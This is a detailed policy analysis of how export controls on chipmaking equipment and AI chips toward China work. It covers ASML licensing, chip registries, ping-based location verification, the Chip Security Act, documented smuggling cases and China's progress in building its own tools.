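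Fedasiuk and Torres prefer limits on capability, such as how accurately a scanner aligns one layer with the next, because officials could measure this without deciding whether a buyer was honest. But a limit strict enough to cover the NXT:1980i would also cover machines that 28-nanometre fabs use every day. BIS decided against countrywide licensing for such machines in December 2024 for that reason, though it acknowledged that targeted controls are more complex than broad ones.

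A limit on capability determines which machines a government will restrict, but not where the restriction applies. Fedasiuk and Torres would combine it with a presumption of denial for all of China and stop ASML from servicing machines already there. They accept that this would reduce ASML's sales, anger the Dutch government and probably bring Chinese retaliation.

The House committee would go further and restrict every machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers. Fabs use these wafers for most chips of about 90 nanometres and below, so the rule would affect far more than AI chips. It would also be simple to enforce, since officials would need to know only the wafer size and the destination.

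Supporters of a broad ban argue that toolmakers would recover. The committee quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, saying that if China were excluded, the fabs "would be built somewhere else". Patel and colleagues point out that American toolmakers had some of their best years after the 2022 controls. But they also say that Chinese purchases were the main reason for the companies' higher profit margins, so those years are weak evidence of how toolmakers would do without China.

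A countrywide ban would close more of these routes than any other rule, but it would also leave no new machines to offer advanced fabs in return for monitoring. If BIS banned all 300-millimetre equipment, toolmakers could sell new machines only for smaller wafers, which those fabs don't use. The committee doesn't fully resolve this conflict. It also recommends that toolmakers routinely inspect fabs to confirm that permitted machines make only permitted chips, and that suitable machines carry location-tracking technology. Inspections would be much more useful if fabs could still buy machines like the NXT:1980i, although the inspectors would then work for companies that profit from the sales.

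A countrywide licence requirement could keep that possibility open if officials refused sales by default but approved them for fabs that accepted inspection. A new company would then gain nothing from being unlisted. The Dutch government could already try this with immersion scanners, since it licenses their export.

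## Can AI chips be tracked from the factory to the buyer?

AI chips are much harder to follow than lithography machines, and a chip may pass through several companies before anyone installs it. Even Nvidia, which designs most of them, doesn't know where they all are. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) argues that the company grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up.

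Some researchers have proposed filling this gap by registering each chip at the fab and recording every later owner. The US Congress is considering a narrower measure, which would require checking that exported chips haven't gone to a forbidden country.

### A directory that starts at the fab

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how governments could check that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips to train a forbidden model. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) His plan combines a directory of chips with inspections:

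1. The fab gives each AI chip a unique number and reports it to the directory.
2. Each seller reports the buyer, so the directory always shows the current owner.
3. While the chip runs, its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) occasionally saves a copy of the part of the AI model in its memory.
4. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data and settings.
5. Inspectors pick chips at random from the owner's entries in the directory and check that the saved copies match the training records. The owner can hand over mathematical fingerprints of both, which protects trade secrets.

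Inspectors don't need to examine many chips. If a share f of the owner's chips took part in a forbidden training run and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 2% of the chips took part and inspectors check 200 at random, they have about a 98% chance of checking at least one that took part, whether the owner has 20,000 chips or a million.

But inspectors can't pick a chip that isn't in the directory. A company with 10,000 registered chips and 5,000 secret ones could do all its forbidden training on the secret ones and pass every inspection. The plan therefore starts at the fab, before anyone can hide a chip. Owners would also have to provide proof whenever they wrote off a chip, since a company could otherwise report 500 chips as burnt out and sell them to a smuggler.

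Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his plan needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI had identified the data centres that house only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large data centres.

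### What the treaty proposals assume about fabs

Several later papers propose using a directory like Shavit's to enforce an international agreement on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight such proposals and divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the agreement, making sure all new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips.

Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of where chips are, and six would track production. They differ more in how they would oversee chip factories. Wasil and colleagues (2024), Scher and Thiergart (2025) and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would send in inspectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) and a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) would instead control exports of chipmaking equipment and limit how many chips factories may produce. The other three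 proposals, by Aguirre, by Baker and colleagues, and by Miotti and colleagues, include none of these three measures, so they depend more on honest reports from chipmakers and owners.

Only two of the eight proposals therefore use the toolmakers' position directly. For most of the proposals, ASML's monopoly on EUV matters because it keeps the number of advanced fabs small. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same fact when they argue that tracking new chips is feasible. If tracking failed, governments could halt production because they would have only a handful of factories to close. Koopmanschap and Barten also judge that nobody could secretly build a fab for the most advanced AI chips, which seems right for now.

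A directory that relied on TSMC and ASML would miss the AI processors that SMIC openly makes for Huawei without EUV machines. The draft treaty would require any fab that governments couldn't track to stop production, but withholding EUV machines can't force SMIC to stop using the machines it already has. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave out politics and sovereignty, so their conclusion that the system would work today assumes that China has already agreed to it.

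The search for hidden chips will probably fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If better training methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips, more of the data centres capable of training them would fall below that size.

Registration also can't prove that nobody altered the chip during design or manufacture to make it keep false logs. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the defences against such tampering, found that none was sufficient alone, and recommended combining several.

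### Measuring distance by delay

It is much easier to check which country a chip is in than what it computes. The owner could report the location, or the chip could report its GPS position, but a smuggler can falsify both. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends measuring how long the chip takes to answer a signal, which is less precise than GPS but harder to fake. IAPS considers the method precise enough to help enforce export controls.

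The check, often called a ping, works as follows:

1. A trusted server near the chip's declared location sends it a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and replies immediately.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most half that time going one way, so

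maximum distance = 200 km × t/2.

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to make the round trip between the server and the chip, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A cheater can delay the reply, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that extra delay only widens the area where the chip might be, so a slow reply is inconclusive.

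Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, and the mainland is farther.

| Round trip from a server in Singapore | Maximum distance | Could the chip be in Hainan or mainland China? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | No |
| 19 milliseconds | 1,900 km | No |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | Possibly |

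These limits assume that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals in air travel at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a state that built a special radio link could answer from farther away. To account for this, an inspector would assume that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away, which still rules out China in this example.

The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply from a chip within 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip was still in Vietnam. Ordinary network delays could easily exceed that.

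The check also relies on the key staying secret. If a smuggler copied the key out of a chip, a small computer in Singapore could respond to the check while the chip was in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to copy the key. They propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware, and re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. A regulator would want much larger tests, including attempts to imitate a chip, before relying on this method.

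### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five ways of locating chips: physical inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. It judged each by whether it was accurate, secure and repeatable, and whether officials could verify the result. Only physical inspections and pings passed. All the others fell short on security, and some on accuracy or verifiability as well (Feldgoise, in Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

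CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of pings and physical inspections. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar in every scenario. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it is plausible because a server can ping thousands of chips for less than it costs to send an inspector to one data centre. CSET recommends using pings for most checks, with a small number of physical inspections.

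The inspections are needed partly because a smuggled chip can stay offline. The server then gets no response and can't determine the chip's location. Chips that haven't been smuggled also fail to respond when the machine they are in breaks or their data centre loses its connection.

Suppose, using invented figures, that smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million exported chips and keep them all offline. If 1% of the other 990,000 fail any given monthly check, the system flags 9,900 undiverted chips along with the 10,000 diverted ones, so only about half the alerts are correct. Three failures in a row would be much stronger evidence of diversion. If failures among undiverted chips were independent from month to month, only about one of those chips would fail three times in a row. In practice, undiverted chips in storage could stay offline for months, so someone would still have to visit to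 check.

BIS could not investigate thousands of alerts itself. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as so limited that stopping chip smuggling has been almost impossible. Chip companies would have to rule out broken equipment before reporting a case. Feldgoise says that pings would give officials leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

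### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would make exporters of advanced AI chips check for diversion. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it covers chips in the two export-control categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0.

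The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) allows software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanisms, so it doesn't necessarily require a new chip design. The draft before Congress in November 2026 would let exporters use inspections, statements from companies or pings, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). The Commerce Department would decide which to accept. That choice matters a great deal because a smuggler could sign a false statement that his chips were still in Malaysia.

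The committee also gave Commerce more time, as Rehman (2026) shows by comparing the two versions in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

| Requirement | Bill of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after the act becomes law | One year |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year |
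| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce requires suitable stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the president signed the act on December 31, 2026, with these deadlines, exported chips would need a basic mechanism by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. These are the latest dates the law would allow, so Commerce could act sooner.

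Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare. Her worry is reasonable, although the wording would let Commerce order surprise visits. The committee version also allows, but doesn't require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. That record would bring the law much closer to Shavit's directory.

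The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could do it, Newsroom America reported in November. Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is still believable, because Nvidia already offers customers an optional location service, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. That service won't catch smugglers because they can decline it.

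Security is a more serious objection than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read messages. It also argues that location methods are unreliable and untested on a large scale. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, replies that location checks don't involve decryption. Companies would keep the data and notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

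This addresses the fear of government surveillance better than the fear of hackers. Any new firmware on millions of chips could contain a flaw that attackers could exploit, although firmware that only signs a random number gives them much less to exploit than firmware that can switch a chip off. Foreign buyers may still distrust the firmware, and Beijing has objected to the wider package of chip bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

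The December defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

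### How diverted chips reach China

The simplest way to smuggle chips is to buy them through a company that hides the real customer. Nvidia and other designers often sell through server makers, distributors and resellers, and a smuggler needs to deceive only one of them. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through a company that claimed to deal in property. They allege that 400 A100 chips reached China before officials stopped further shipments. Some customers in China are public institutions. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records to trace universities' purchases of restricted chips.

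Other chips go to a real company in a country where the sale is allowed, and someone there sends them on. Kondi also traced shipments through Southeast Asia and examined who owned an importer that had bought $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with lying to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Later that year, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that they had illegally exported or tried to export. People in the wider network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

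Some smugglers prepare for inspections too. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to send servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers through the alleged scheme. Prosecutors say the defendants used thousands of dummy servers to make auditors think the real ones were still there. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels could have missed the diversion.

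A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, call remote access through cloud companies the easiest route for restricted users. This is often lawful, because US rules mainly control where a chip goes. The December defence bill would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

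### How many chips have smugglers moved?

By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner notes that these would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. They make up about 2% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. The number is much more significant for China, because it falls within the range of estimates for Huawei's entire production of AI chips in 2025.

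No one has counted the smuggled chips directly. Court cases and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Washington think tank CNAS have used these reports to estimate the total with statistical models. Their estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling they assume stays hidden.

Feldgoise explains that estimates of chip smuggling are so uncertain because the hidden share could be 50% or 90%. If the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips (an invented figure), the total would be 200,000 in the first case and a million in the second. Finding another large scheme wouldn't necessarily resolve this uncertainty, because it could mean either that there is more smuggling than researchers thought or that investigators have become better at finding it.

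An earlier simulation by CNAS (2023), which predates most of the known cases, suggested that smugglers could move from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, worth $5–7 billion. Subtracting 140,000 from 450,000 would leave at least 310,000 for 2025, but the two figures may come from different models, so the difference isn't good evidence that smuggling more than doubled.

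Satellites may miss even a large number of smuggled chips if they are spread across many data centres. If smugglers split 450,000 chips with the power of an H100 evenly among fifty data centres, each would hold 9,000, slightly below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

### Which routes would tracking catch?

US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments that they consider likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Investigators have to choose the right shipment in advance, and a smuggler who unpacks the servers can find the device. Pinging, by contrast, checks the chip itself and can continue for years.

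| Route | What a ping would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A front company sends chips to China | No answer, or an answer too slow to rule out China | The company may have closed by then |
| A buyer resells chips through a third country | The same, if the chips go to China | A slow or missing answer doesn't identify the new owner |
| An owner shows dummy servers to inspectors | The missing chips can't answer from the declared site | A smuggler may have copied their keys |
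| A Chinese company rents chips abroad | A normal answer from the declared site | Location says nothing about the user |
| An owner has chips without the mechanism | Nothing | An update may be impossible, or the owner may refuse it |
| A front company orders its own chips from a foundry | Nothing, unless the designer includes the mechanism | The designer controls the chip's firmware |

Tracking would help most against the large schemes in the New York and Texas cases, where physical chips allegedly moved to China, and it might have ended them sooner. If a thousand chips stop responding a month after delivery, the chip designer can refuse the buyer's next order without waiting years for an indictment. A directory of owners would help investigators decide which sale to examine first.

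Neither would stop a company that needs only one delivery. In the compliance model described earlier, a buyer obeys because it could lose future supply. A shell company set up for a single purchase doesn't need future supply, so the seller has to investigate it before shipping.

Remote use is the biggest gap in location tracking, because the chips stay where the exporter said they would. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which would return the same location ping whether it was serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China.

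This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but not against checking it. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, separates checks on where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. To check who is using a chip, cloud companies would have to find out who their customers are and who owns them. Only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare require this. A Chinese developer could still rent chips through a front company, so governments might end up with hidden cloud customers instead of hidden chip buyers. But the cloud company would keep control of the chips and could end the service as soon as it discovered the deception.

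### Could toolmakers or foundries supply the information?

ASML couldn't keep a directory of chips even if a government ordered it to. A scanner prints many copies of the same pattern on each wafer, so the chips are still indistinguishable when they leave the machine. Equipment at the foundry or packaging company normally writes an individual number into each chip during testing, after the wafer has left ASML's machine for the last time. Other toolmakers have the same problem, and none of them takes part in the sale of the finished chip.

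A foundry can supply much more information. TSMC knows which designer ordered each wafer. It also does most of the advanced packaging, so it can count the finished processors. BIS already requires foundries to check the designers that order from them, so it could plausibly require a list of chip numbers as well.

Suppose TSMC reports that it made a million processors for one designer. The designer reports 990,000 sales and 10,000 defective chips, and the current owners can account for 950,000. The directory shows 40,000 missing chips. TSMC's figure confirms that the designer reported every chip, but only the companies that sold and installed the missing ones could say where they went.

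Governments can therefore use foundries to make sure every chip enters the directory, but they need designers, server makers and cloud companies to keep it up to date. Nvidia is a better company to pressure for these updates than TSMC because it is American, can update its chips' firmware, and can refuse to sell to a particular buyer without interrupting anyone else's supply.

Pressure on foundries would be more useful against designers that a government can't easily reach. BIS could forbid TSMC to ship AI processors unless the designer had registered them and included a way to verify their location. A foreign designer would then have to accept tracking to get its chips made. Such a rule would have made it harder for Huawei to obtain TSMC dies through front companies, since each die would have needed a registered owner and a working location check. The front company could still have registered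 false information, and Huawei could have removed any check that depended on firmware it controlled, so the first warning might have been that the chips didn't respond to location checks.

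## How long can the leverage last, and how can China push back?

BIS can make TSMC check its customers, but it lacks that leverage over SMIC, and Chinese toolmakers are learning to replace foreign machines. Chinese-made equipment accounted for about 35% of the machines installed in China's fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Its share of the value of new purchases was only about 23%, Lee Hyung-doo (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper ETNews. If both figures cover the same machines, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as a foreign one, probably because Chinese toolmakers do best in the simpler steps of chipmaking.

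### Machines that China can and can't replace

*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) updates CSET's market share figures. Chinese companies gained the most in deposition equipment and in ion implanters, the type of machine that Applied Materials illegally sent to SMIC. They had 0.2% of world sales in lithography.

Chinese etching and deposition machines are well past the prototype stage. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports that their makers have record orders running into 2027, although component shortages could delay deliveries. Nine of the ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 14% to 49% in the first half of 2026, but Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that their gross margins mostly didn't rise with it.

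China is much weaker in measurement and inspection equipment. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that American and allied companies had 100% of this market (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). He was probably rounding up, since Chinese firms such as Skyverse sell inspection machines.

| Type of machine | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
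|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | In regular use |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | In regular use, with orders into 2027 |
| Deposition | 9.8% | In regular use, with orders into 2027 |
| Measurement and inspection | Near zero, according to McGuire | Fabs still depend on foreign machines |
| Immersion DUV | 0.2% for all lithography | First few machines, still in need of testing |
| EUV | None | A prototype that makes light but no working chips |

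The memory maker YMTC has gone furthest in replacing foreign equipment. American suppliers provided about half of its equipment before the 2022 controls, and YMTC now wants Chinese companies to provide 70%. It still needs foreign machines for its most advanced memory, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026).

Foreign leverage is likely to last until Chinese fabs have a substitute for the machine that is hardest to replace. A fab with Chinese machines for every step except lithography would still have to stop production if it lost its scanners, so replacing 70% of the machines doesn't remove 70% of the leverage. But the leverage passes to whoever controls the hardest machine to replace. As Chinese fabs replace American etching and deposition machines, Washington depends more on the Dutch government's control over ASML.

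### The first Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The company combines teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. The technology outlet The Information reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT among the first customers, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

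This is the start of production, but the machines aren't ready for large-scale use. Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Unlike a prototype, a production machine has to print good patterns on thousands of wafers quickly, with every layer aligned and few breakdowns. Even at 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need about 15 years to replace the 300 or so immersion machines China already has.

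Forecasts for immersion DUV seem to conflict. Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to produce the machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published a month before the news about Aishengna, suggests the mid-2030s. It calculates dates from ASML's history in two ways:

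1. It takes the time the world industry needed to get from its first research machines to commercial production, and adds this to the year China started.
2. It matches China's best machine to an old ASML model, and adds the time that ASML and its customers needed from there. Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's machines of 2007, for instance, and TSMC began 7-nanometre production with ASML's machines 11 years later, so China would get there in 2036.

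| Method | Commercial 7-nanometre chips with Chinese immersion DUV | Commercial 5-nanometre chips with Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of the whole industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Pace of ASML's products | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

The two forecasts differ mostly because they are about different achievements. UBS puts China roughly where ASML was in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion machine. Five years later ASML introduced the first model of its main immersion line, so at the same pace China could have a solid production machine by about 2031. ASML's customers then took another nine years to reach 7-nanometre chips.

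China could develop scanners faster than ASML did. It knows which approaches worked, employs former ASML engineers, can take apart the ASML machines it owns, and has AI systems that can write much of the software. But its parts suppliers have less experience, and the AI Futures Project points out that Chinese fabs have avoided domestic scanners whenever they could get ASML's. This has slowed Chinese toolmakers, because toolmakers improve their machines by fixing what goes wrong in a working fab. A ban on ASML's sales would give the fabs more reason to use domestic scanners.

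### The EUV prototype

China has had an EUV prototype since early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light but had not made working chips as of the latest public reports. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, so the prototype isn't evidence that China can make those parts.

In October 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the source was three to five years from mass production. ASML's first high-volume EUV machine had a source of about 250 watts and could print about 125 wafers an hour. If speed depended only on the power of the light, a machine with a 15-watt source would print seven or eight.

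Two Korean specialists doubt that such announcements are strong evidence about production (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks they may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. UBS considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within a decade, and the AI Futures Project gives similar dates.

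### How many AI chips does China make?

In 2025, Huawei made 1.4% to 5.7% as many AI chips as the roughly 14 million expected from American companies, according to the House Select Committee. The committee's figures are still the best public comparison, but they compare companies rather than countries, since American companies have most of their chips made in Taiwan.

Comparing chip counts overstates Huawei's relative output because its chips are weaker. McGuire put the best Chinese AI chip at 20% of the processing power of the best American one. If that ratio held for every chip, Huawei would have produced between 0.3% and 1.1% as much computing power. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since many of the 14 million chips were not the best available. But some of Huawei's 2025 processors contained dies that TSMC had made earlier, so China's own manufacturing was smaller than Huawei's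 output.

McGuire expected the gap in quality to widen. According to the companies' published plans, Huawei's best chip at the end of 2027 will have 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's best. Those plans could change, and the Huawei figure depends on SMIC staying at about 7 nanometres.

### Would tighter controls help or backfire?

McGuire calls equipment controls the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China. He argues that these machines are harder to copy than almost anything else and that the controls are already working. China's best chipmakers were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by 2025. He wants to close the remaining gaps in the controls by restricting far more machines for all of China and ending allied servicing of machines there. He would also forbid any fab worldwide that uses American machines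 from using Chinese ones.

His evidence is more about how advanced the chips are than how many China can make. He accepts that China will probably make more of its 7-nanometre chips.

Critics answer that controls give Chinese fabs a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers and deprive foreign toolmakers of the sales that pay for research. Some people in the Chinese industry agree with the first point. They told Yicai Global that the restrictions had sped up the growth of domestic toolmakers so much that there were now too many (*China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply*).

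CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written in late 2024, is the most careful attempt to test these claims. It shows that China wanted to replace foreign machines long before the current American chip controls began in 2018 with restrictions on the telecoms company ZTE. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a 2015 roadmap set targets that included Chinese immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

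But American pressure can still strengthen China's existing ambition to replace foreign equipment. CSIS found that the ZTE case frightened Chinese companies into action. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, YMTC began a campaign to remove American equipment. The campaign occupied more than 800 people full-time. CSIS argues, however, that wanting to replace foreign machines doesn't make companies able to do it. The 2022 controls also took away the American parts and experts that Chinese toolmakers had relied on.

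The market shares don't settle the matter. CSIS calculated that Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of China's purchases in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15%. Lee's figure for 2025 is 23%, so the share has risen by 8 to 13 percentage points since CSIS's data end, if the three are comparable. Part of this rise may come from the end of stockpiling. If Chinese toolmakers sell $10 billion of machines while foreign sales fall from $40 billion to $33 billion, their share rises from 20% to 23% even though they have sold nothing more. (These amounts are invented.)

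The pattern across machine types also fits both sides. Chinese companies gained in deposition and ion implanters, where American suppliers had lost customers, and hardly at all in lithography, where ASML could keep selling. But lithography is also the hardest step to copy. CSIS adds that China came to dominate solar-cell equipment without any controls, so free trade wouldn't necessarily have kept it dependent. Controls probably speed up substitution where a Chinese machine is nearly good enough and gain time where it isn't, as with EUV, where China has produced one prototype after seven years without access to the machines.

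The argument that export controls leave toolmakers with less money for research looked weak in CSIS's data. From 2016 to 2024, the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year, partly because Chinese fabs were stockpiling. That has started to change, with China's share of ASML's machine sales falling to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, although demand from other countries has been strong.

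A broad ban would cost more than the controls have so far. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese fabs to spend $60.7 billion on equipment in 2028, according to TrendForce. Foreign toolmakers would get about $47 billion of that if Chinese toolmakers kept their 23% share, but about $30 billion if the Chinese share rose to 50%, even without a new ban. Foreign toolmakers are likely to lose some of these sales whatever Washington does, which weakens the case for avoiding a ban to protect their sales.

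CSIS also found that American authority has weakened. Chinese customers have begun asking toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the work. The three largest American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.6 times the value of US exports of such machines to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Washington now has to rely more on its rules for foreign-made goods, which its allies dislike.

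### Rare earths and Nexperia

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, including those in chipmaking machines. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week.

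The licensing also gave Beijing information. Western companies complained that the Commerce Ministry asked them for production details and customer lists before it would approve a shipment. Many buyers apparently answered because they needed the magnets. A government would try to strike the same bargain with a fab, offering chipmaking machines in exchange for information.

That October China went further, announcing that foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would examine each request connected with advanced chips or the machines that make them. These rules closely resembled the American ones on foreign-made equipment. After presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States in turn suspended its rule on companies owned by Entity List members.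 China had therefore used rare earths to get Washington to shelve an export control, at least for a time. Its earlier ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States, announced a day after the December 2024 equipment rules, had achieved nothing comparable.

China's leverage over rare earths can also weaken over time. The US Defense Department bought a stake in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price.

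The Nexperia dispute showed how China can put pressure on a U.S. ally. Nexperia belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which is on the Entity List, and makes simple, cheap chips in the Netherlands and elsewhere. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major company decisions, saying it feared the loss of technology and production. Days later, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70% of its chips. Honda had to cut production in North America. China then relaxed the ban, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

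The case was about ownership, not monitoring. But a Dutch minister considering inspection conditions on ASML's servicing licences will remember that China can respond by stopping supplies to European car factories.

### Laws against compliance, and suspicion of tracking

Two Chinese rules from 2021 make it legally risky to help a foreign government. One lets the Commerce Ministry forbid Chinese companies from obeying a foreign law it considers unjustified. The other, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, forbids anyone from helping to carry out discriminatory measures against Chinese organisations, which can sue for damages. In May 2025 the ministry warned that following American guidance against using Huawei's AI chips could break this law.

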